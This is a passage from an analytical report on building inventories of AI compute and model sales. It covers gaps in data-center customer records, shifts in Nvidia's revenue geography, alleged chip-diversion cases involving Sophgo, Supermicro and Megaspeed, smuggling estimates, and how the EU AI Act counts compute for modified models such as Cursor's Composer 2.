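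On 1 December, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of the companies bringing in Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The gap in his records could be large. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could power 500,000 H100s if all of it went to AI chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each. The real number is probably far lower, since data centers also run ordinary websites and business software, but the government has no customer records that would show what it is.

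### What a contract keeps private

Some operators know their customers but have promised not to name them. Tan notes that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that nobody had previously required them to disclose customer information. These agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires. A statute can therefore require operators to disclose names that they could not give in a voluntary questionnaire, even if they wanted to.

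The operators will soon need the information for another reason. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts foreign data centers from supplying "significant" computing power to companies in China and some other places. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that operators have 90 days to obtain licences. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the conglomerate YTL, which rents out data-center space in Johor, says the rule does not affect its colocation services. On YTL's reading, the duty falls on the tenant that sells computing time, so an official who asked only the landlord about Chinese customers could learn nothing and have no grounds for complaint.

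Tan recommends a secure, confidential channel through which operators could identify themselves to the authorities without exposing commercial information. This would probably increase reporting but leave the public inventory incomplete. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty can already choose to show their annual reports only to the treaty's secretariat and other members. When the Stimson Center (2025), a research institute in Washington, analysed the reports, it could use only the public ones, so it lacked figures from members that had met their duty to report by filing privately.

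### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

The list Malaysia wants would have to come from further up the supply chain, such as from Nvidia's sales records. But Nvidia's published accounts show that even a seller's accurate figures may not reveal where its chips went.

Until the autumn of 2025, Nvidia divided its revenue among countries by where it sent the invoice, which made Singapore look like one of its biggest markets. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion there, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore were under 2%, according to Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data graphics. In a late-2024 quarterly filing, a copy of which is on CapEdge, Nvidia explained that most of the goods behind the Singapore revenue went to other places and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant".

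Singapore's government checked this claim after reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained chips through the country. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told lawmakers that Nvidia had attributed 22% of its sales to Singapore in the three months to October 2024, while physical deliveries there were less than 1% of its revenue (Fortune, 2025). He said central billing was common among global companies. The share of sales attributed to Singapore was again 22% in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia said US-based customers had ordered more than 99% of the controlled data-center computing products it billed to Singapore, according to the technology news site Wccftech.

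A share of Nvidia's revenue that hardly matters to investors could still matter a great deal to someone counting AI chips. Two per cent of the fiscal 2025 total is $2.6 billion, which would buy about 87,000 AI chips at an assumed $30,000 each. That is more than ten times the batch in the running example. Actual deliveries were below this limit and included other products.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025, Nvidia switched to the location of its customers' headquarters. It believes that this gives a better picture of the geography of its revenue, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, and it recalculated earlier years to match. Fiscal 2025 therefore exists in two versions, here in billions of dollars:

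| Country | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not shown separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

China's figure is 46% higher on the new basis, although the sales are the same. Singapore is now counted in "Other". In the quarter to July 2025, its 22% share by billing location was worth about $10.3 billion, while all the countries in "Other" total $959 million on the new basis. Anyone who followed Singapore's figures across the change without reading the notes would have seen an apparent fall of more than 90%.

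A customer's headquarters is probably a better guide than an invoice to who decided on a purchase, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Nvidia (2026) warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the direct customer's headquarters. Its direct customers include distributors and server makers, and it classes the companies that buy through them as indirect customers. In the quarter to July 2026, it attributed $27.0 billion, 28% of its revenue, to customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Many of the chips they bought were probably destined for other countries. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

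Customers with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter, but shipments of Hopper data-center products to China came to less than 1% of data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The rest may include gaming processors, or servers that a Chinese manufacturer sold abroad, but the accounts don't separate these. One direct customer provided 16% of that quarter's revenue, about $15 billion. The accounts don't name it because accounting rules require a company to disclose that it depends on such a customer, but not who the customer is.

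### Putting a number on coverage

A simple formula combines these gaps. Coverage is the share of all compute that an inventory correctly records, and it is the product of three other shares:

coverage = share in scope × share reporting × share reported accurately

The share reporting refers only to compute within the scheme's scope, and the share reported accurately refers only to compute that somebody has reported. As an illustration, suppose that a scheme covers 80% of compute, that the holders of 75% of this amount report, and that 95% of what they report is accurate:

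0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.57

Each factor is fairly high, but together they leave 43% of the compute out of the inventory. Of a million identical chips, 200,000 are outside the scope, another 200,000 belong to holders who don't report, and 30,000 are reported incorrectly. Correcting every report would raise coverage only from 57% to 60%. Coverage would rise to 76% if every holder within scope reported, and to about 71% if the scope included all chips.

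The shares have to be measured in compute. If a hundred companies own AI chips and five of them hold 71% of the compute, reports from those five cover more than twice as much compute as reports from the other ninety-five. For the same reason, the UN Register can cover most of the arms trade with reports from fewer than half of all states.

An analyst who trusts the 57% can estimate the true total by dividing the 570,000 correctly recorded chips by 0.57, which gives a million. But the same calculation can give far too low an estimate for the chips that governments care about most. Suppose that 50,000 of the million serve customers whom the holders would rather not reveal, and that the holders of only 10% of these chips report, instead of 75%. If the other two factors stay the same, coverage of this group is 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.95, or 7.6%, so the inventory contains 3,800 of its chips. Dividing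 by 0.57 gives an estimate of about 6,700, compared with the true number of 50,000.

The analyst couldn't detect this problem from the overall figure, because coverage of the whole million stays at 57% if the holders of the other 950,000 chips report at a rate of 78%, only slightly above the average. Statisticians call this non-response bias, and recruiting more volunteers doesn't necessarily fix it. If the new reports come from companies with nothing to hide, overall coverage rises while the group of interest stays at 7.6%, and the analyst becomes more confident in an estimate that is just as wrong.

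UNODA's 90% figure has this weakness because a government that secretly arms one side in a war is unlikely to report the shipment. A data center in Malaysia now has more reason not to report its customers if some are Chinese, because naming them could reveal that it needs an American licence.

The share reporting is also hard to measure, because it requires knowing how many chips are held by companies that don't report. Suppose companies the analyst has never heard of hold another 200,000 chips within the scheme's scope. True coverage is then 570,000 out of 1.2 million, or 47.5%, but the analyst still calculates 57%, because these companies are missing from both the reports and the list of companies that should have reported.

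## How false customer information hides buyers and users

A supplier can include every sale in its total and still name the wrong customer, if the buyer lied about who the chips are for. American export controls give buyers a reason to lie, because they bar China from buying the most advanced chips, which companies in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could for years buy freely. The three largest publicly known cases involve a foundry, a server maker and a cloud provider.

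### Sophgo's order and Huawei's processors

In the first case, TSMC's records showed an ordinary customer, Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo sent TSMC a design and ordered wafers, so TSMC knew the design, the number of wafers and Sophgo's name. Its records did not mention Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that US rules had barred TSMC from supplying without a licence since September 2020.

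In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipping to its customer Sophgo. TSMC could not have discovered the mismatch between the named customer and the chip's actual user from its paperwork alone, because the order, the wafers and the invoices all matched.

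Outside estimates of the quantity run to millions of dies. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in March 2025 that government sources had told him of more than 2 million. A month later Reuters quoted Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, who put the number that matched Sophgo's design at almost 3 million. Huawei's newer processor, the 910C, combines two such dies, and Allen's sources said that about three quarters of 910Cs survived packaging. Two million dies would therefore make

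2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 processors,

and 3 million would make about 1.1 million. Each has roughly four fifths of an H100's peak speed, so together they would match some 600,000 to 900,000 H100s. That assumes Huawei also had enough high-bandwidth memory for all of them, which outsiders can't confirm.

The die inside Huawei's processor is the firmest evidence in the case. Nobody has publicly established how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, or who arranged it. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, and Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence, and tightened the rules on what foundries must check and report. Reuters reported in April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC was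 still under investigation in June, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute.

TSMC's total output figure was correct, so an official with its production reports could have counted all of these dies, but would have listed them under Sophgo. An analyst who estimated Huawei's output from the capacity of SMIC, its foundry in China, would have missed them. Comparing TSMC's deliveries with Sophgo's sales might have raised suspicion sooner, since millions of AI dies should have appeared in many Sophgo products.

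### The $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers

The second case involves the server maker Supermicro, further down the supply chain. By April 2026 the Justice Department had indicted several people who worked for the company and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse them of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a buyer that was passing the servers on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s.

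Supermicro recorded sales to a real company outside China, which the indictment calls Company-1, and Nvidia recorded chip sales to Supermicro. Neither company's records listed the brokers who, according to prosecutors, moved most of the servers onward, or the Chinese customers who received them. In the Sophgo case, only the supplier's customers are known to have been in a position to mislead it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that some of the seller's own people directed the orders, so the false information came partly from inside the company that would have had to report the sale.

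If the indictment is right, the compliance checks worked poorly. Prosecutors allege that the defendants misled Supermicro's compliance staff about where the servers were, and that Company-1 had no room to store or use the quantities it was buying. An outsider could have checked whether it had the room. At about 2 kilowatts for each B200 and 1.4 for each older chip, including cooling, 80,000 chips need roughly 136 megawatts. A company that can't point to a data center of that size is probably not the user.

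Other checks have had a different purpose. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff, who came to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

The export-control agency BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment made the allegations public. In the meantime, anyone outside who counted chips would have counted these servers as being in Company-1's country.

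The charges had not been proven in court when Epoch AI reviewed them at the end of April 2026. Prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the total, reached China in April and May 2025. Beyond that, they say only that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived in total.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

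Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing time from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It bought from both Nvidia and a server maker, Aivres, so Nvidia's invoices would have covered only some of its purchases.

Customs records provide a fuller total. Thairath Online, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Malaysian and Indonesian data show imports of at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The hardware contained about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of those imported.

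This gap has several possible explanations besides smuggling. Chips may have been in transit or in a warehouse that nobody visited. Some may have arrived after Nvidia's count, or left for a country where they were legal. Nvidia says it checked warehouses as well as data centers, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarised the Bloomberg findings, but its teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all 50,000 chips reached China.

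Even a perfect match between imports and installed chips would not have shown who rented the chips. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, which American rules permitted at the time as long as the chips stayed outside China. Reuters obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek account of the Reuters report, describes two entries for an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The records don't identify the final users and contain no evidence that hardware reached China.

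The entries are also hard to convert into a number of chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which suggests full racks of 72 chips rather than ordinary eight-chip servers. If so, the 440 systems held nearly 32,000 chips. Someone who took "system" to mean a server would count 3,520.

#### The inspection and the blacklist

Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, the department said in a joint statement with the Justice Department in mid-November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal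 investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

The agents met Megaspeed in Singapore, but its known data centers are in Malaysia and Indonesia. In Singapore, the agents could check the managers' statements and files, but they could not locate 50,000 chips in two other countries. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, relays an account from two people familiar with the case that Singapore's authorities wanted American help tracing server shipments and got little of it.

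Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed may also have been incomplete. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and he has asked whether the ban covered two of its subsidiaries. If it didn't, Nvidia could truthfully have reported no further sales to Megaspeed while chips still reached the group.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that the filing cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The listing doesn't establish that any of the seven diverted chips. Alibaba denied ever doing so,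 and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said that it complies with all applicable laws. McGuire questioned whether the listing blocked sales of chips made outside the United States, since it lacked a footnote that Commerce often uses for that purpose. BIS replied that its existing rules already covered such sales.

#### A rack in Shanghai

Later that week Bloomberg reported that Blackwell hardware, which requires an American licence to ship to China, was in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. A local company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site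 tied to Alice Huang*.

Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the equipment, but within days a spokesman said the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte said the equipment was never meant for Shanghai and that the company didn't know how it got there, according to *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

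The serial number is stronger evidence than the gap of 50,000 because it links a particular machine in China to a particular sale in Malaysia, but it covers far fewer chips. It doesn't identify the people in between, and LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware. Shanghai Shuoyao confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed but called the relationship an ordinary commercial one.

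#### What Nvidia told Congress

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave Congress two written statements in the first week of December. He told two House committees, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the second statement concerns only Huang's belief at the time, so a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict it. Huang also dropped an assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws, and added that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

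Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had agreed under oath in the closed session that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to the same committees. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of Foreign Affairs, said afterwards that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes chips for video games. These are politicians' summaries of testimony that the public couldn't hear. *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department waited a long time to list Megaspeed, will also answer senators in private.

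### Estimates of all diverted chips

Researchers use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate undiscovered cases. They run a calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and see how much the results vary.

CNAS published an early estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, working cloud providers act as fronts, buying much larger quantities from server makers or chip designers and passing some of them on. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips would make up about 1% of the training compute China acquired that year at the bottom of the range, and 40% at the top.

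The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

Epoch AI extended the estimate to the end of 2025 using two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and journalism, covers chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Resale evidence covers how many vendors there are inside China and how much each sells. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and enter the Chinese resale market, so the two methods should give similar totals.

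The diversion side starts from twelve alleged cases that add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the list. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments. It allows for chips that never reached China, takes off about 20% for inaccurate reports, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, for which its central guess is 25%. A rough version by hand counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the remaining 30,000:

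(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide almost entirely because the detection rate is uncertain. Raising the rate from 25% to 80% in the calculation above lowers the result to about 190,000, and cutting it to 10% raises the result to 1.5 million. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI based its central value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its write-up gives the upper limit as 80% in the text but 60% in a note.

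The model's resale method multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. In the middle of both ranges, about 75 vendors would sell 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. The model then adds chips that users import without a vendor, about 18% of the total in the central case. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

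The headline estimate, which combines the two with more weight on diversion, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The yearly estimates below are in number of chips. The third is by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who projected the CNAS figure forward.

| Estimate | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
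| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market, some of that error carries over to the others. The combined interval is narrower than either of the two that went into it because averaging separate random draws cancels some of their errors. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that both methods share, and both rely heavily on the same few newspapers and on what brokers told reporters.

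### How much weight the estimates can carry

The estimates are good enough to show that smuggling isn't negligible. If 660,000 chips were smuggled, they would make up about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Counting them would raise Chinese companies' share of the world total from just over 5%, Epoch AI's figure for legal holdings, to roughly 8%. The world total wouldn't change, because Nvidia's sales already include these chips. They would have to be subtracted from the holdings of buyers elsewhere, and a simulation can't show which buyers.

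The estimates also don't cover everything that false customer information can hide. The twelve cases exclude the Sophgo dies, which might amount to as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in the central estimate. Epoch AI doesn't count chips in Malaysia or Indonesia that Chinese companies rent, either. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and found a consistent pattern of diversion. It counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

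Nvidia long rejected claims that its chips were being smuggled into China. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of its chips had been sold there over three months, the company said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia was involved or knew. Nvidia had earlier called Anthropic's claims about smuggling methods "tall tales". Huang once argued that the company's largest systems were too big to smuggle, though the rack in Shanghai weighs about a tonne and a half.

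In December 2025, Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* quoted an Nvidia spokesperson who still described the export system as "rigorous and comprehensive", although the owner of a Houston company had already pleaded guilty in the case it covered. Prosecutors valued the chips his network shipped or tried to ship at $160 million or more, which would be about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. According to the plea deal, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

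That guilty plea refutes the claim that no evidence exists, but critics can still object that it covers only 1,776 chips, about 1% of those in Epoch AI's list of cases, and that most of the rest come from allegations no court has tested. If Nvidia is right about Megaspeed and all 50,000 chips turn up in a warehouse, the rough calculation falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100-equivalents, which is still within the published interval. If the Supermicro charges also failed, the remaining 30,000 chips would give only about 96,000 H100-equivalents, well below the interval.

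## Model sales and the base models behind them

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who holds it can copy, whereas a smuggled server has a serial number and must be kept in a building somewhere. Most paying customers never receive the model file. Listing the companies that sell models therefore requires deciding what counts as a sale, then finding out where each seller got its model.

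### What a customer can buy

A sale can take at least five forms. In the table, an API is an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Customers usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Form of sale | What the customer gets | Record it leaves | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of weights | A copy of the file | Contract or download log | Later copies |
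| Licence | Permission to run, change or resell the model | Licence agreement, royalty statements | Users of an open licence, who sign nothing |
| API access | The model's answers | Customer account, tokens billed | The account holder's own customers |
| Resale through a cloud | The model's answers, billed by the cloud | Cloud's customer list, its payments to the developer | Customers' names, in the developer's books |
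| Product built on another firm's model | An application | Subscriptions | The base model |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act uses a similarly broad definition. A model reaches the EU market when a company first makes it available there through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. Even internal use can count if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others.

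Who looks like a big seller depends on whether sales are measured by downloads or revenue. A developer that gives its weights away may have millions of downloads and no revenue from them, while a cloud platform can earn a lot from models it didn't train. If a platform and a model's developer both report revenue from the same API calls, adding the two figures counts part of the money twice.

### Who supplies the seller

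A model seller can depend on suppliers of training material, as well as on the developer of its base model and the provider of its computing time. A data supplier licenses, collects or writes this material. The provider of a teacher model sells or gives away that model's outputs, such as solved problems. Training the seller's own model on these outputs is called distillation.

Compute providers bill for chip-hours, and the provider of a teacher model usually bills for tokens, so both can report how much they supplied. The base model can be by far the largest contribution, but there may be no bill for it because many developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

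### Own compute and inherited compute

Suppose a firm takes a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 8,000 H100s from the earlier example would need about 110 days to train the base model and a little over a week for the further training.

If the firm reports only its own training, the report covers 2 ÷ 32, or about 6%, of that total. A reader who didn't know about the base model would conclude that the firm had made a capable model with remarkably little compute. If the firm reports the full 3.2 × 10²⁵ and the base developer reports its 3 × 10²⁵, both figures are correct, but they add up to 6.2 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the compute actually used. The error grows as more firms build on the same base model. If ten such firms and the base developer all report their full totals, the reports add up to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven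 times the true figure of 5 × 10²⁵.

Reporting own compute and inherited compute as separate entries solves the problem. Own compute is what the reporting company used, on its own or rented machines. Inherited compute is all the compute that went into the weights before the company received them, so it equals the base model's own compute plus any compute the base model inherited.

| Company | Own compute (FLOP) | Inherited compute (FLOP) | Total behind its model (FLOP) |
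|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Firm | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Sum | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Not added | Not added |

An official can add up the own-compute column to find how much training took place, or read across a model's row to find how much training went into it. The own-compute entry is also the one to compare with a cloud provider's bill, which for the firm should show about 1.4 million H100-hours if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

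If someone averages the weights of two models that different firms built from this base, the merged model inherits 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the base once, plus two additions of 2 × 10²⁴). Adding the two parents' totals would give 6.4 × 10²⁵, because that counts the base twice. The inherited entry therefore has to name each ancestor and its version, as well as give a number. A firm that doesn't know how much compute its base model took can still name it and leave the figure blank, and an official can fill it in if the base developer reports.

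### The European test for modified models

The European Commission has issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties under the AI Act. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

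The firm in the example added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁵ threshold (one third of the base model's 3 × 10²⁵), so it is not a provider of the modified model. The base developer, if it sells in the EU, has to notify the Commission about its own model. The Commission would then know of 94% of the compute behind the firm's product without knowing that the firm exists. Missing one such firm leaves out little compute, but if fifty firms each added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the same base, they would add 10²⁶ in total, more than three times the base model's training compute, and none of them would have to report it.

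The Commission set the test high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's paperwork. The objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, describes institutions whose fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities using far less than a third of the original compute. Leaving out such small additions would hardly change the total in an inventory of compute, but it would leave gaps in a list of companies that sell materially different models.

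The test also requires the original model's compute. If the modifier doesn't know this figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Oddly, a firm's duties can therefore depend on whether the original developer publishes the figure. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and doesn't count as posing systemic risk. If its developer publishes the figure, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, and a firm that adds 2 × 10²⁴ has no new duties. If the developer keeps the figure secret and nobody can estimate it, the threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10²², and the same firm becomes a provider.

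The documents that the Act requires model providers to give downstream companies don't reliably close this gap. They cover matters such as the model's intended tasks, architecture and training data, but the compute figures go only into the technical documentation for the authorities. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class may be exempt from preparing either set of documents, though they still have to publish a summary of their training data.

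A modifier that crosses the one-third line has to document only its own changes. If the base model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify it. In this case, the guidelines include the compute used to train any weights that the developer started from in the cumulative total. But the developer reports only that total, without separating inherited compute from its own, and the estimate can be off by up to 30%. If a firm added 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the example's base model, the total would be 4.2 × 10²⁵ and the permitted error about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is more than the firm added.

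#### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train on text that another model has written. Under the guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate such text, including discarded attempts, unless the text is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the model that wrote the text.

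These rules leave out nearly all of the teacher's contribution. Suppose the firm has a teacher model with 32 billion active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) write a trillion tokens. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so the job needs

2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6.4 × 10²² FLOP,

about 3% of the firm's own 2 × 10²⁴. Training the teacher might have taken 3 × 10²⁵, and the firm's report would include none of it.

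The exclusion is defensible because the firm didn't copy the teacher's weights, and a popular teacher's training compute would otherwise appear in the totals of thousands of students. A customer who uses the teacher through an API may not know its size, so even the 6.4 × 10²² would be a guess. Industry lobbyists have asked for the generation rule to be dropped too, arguing that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection with the data that ends up in the final training set. An inventory could avoid this dispute by recording the teacher's name and the number of tokens generated, and leaving the teacher's training compute in its developer's entry.

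### Composer 2 and its Chinese base

The best-documented recent case of an unnamed base model is Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor sold the model as part of its code editor, and VentureBeat found no indication that customers could get it anywhere else.

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead attributes the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

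There is no evidence that Cursor used the model without permission. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), and described an authorised commercial partnership under which Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others. The suppliers were therefore on record privately, and only Cursor's public announcement left them out. Cursor would probably have named its base model truthfully if a questionnaire had asked for it.

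Cursor has since been open about the base model, which Rush names as Kimi K2.5 in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's site. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how well they tracked a program's state. The team then trained it further on a large dataset, mostly of code, using Nvidia B300 chips. Last came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and is rewarded for good solutions.

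Reports differ on how much of Composer 2 is Cursor's own work. eWeek reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. If so, the base's share of all compute would be below a quarter, because Cursor's reinforcement learning used additional compute. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor names Kimi K2.5 as the base on the product page and says its own additional training made up 85% of the compute.

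If both percentages refer to all training compute, Cursor's own training used roughly three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times (85 ÷ 15) for Composer 2.5. The two models share a base, so Cursor nearly doubled its own training compute between them. In the earlier example, by contrast, the base model accounted for 94% of the total. Composer 2's ratio is nine times the EU's one-third threshold, although the guidelines predicted that few modifications would reach it.

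The name of the base model lets an outsider go a step further. Moonshot has described training Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens, on top of the 15.5 trillion behind its predecessor K2. The usual approximation for training is six operations per active parameter per token, and Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, which gives

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 30.5 × 10¹² ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

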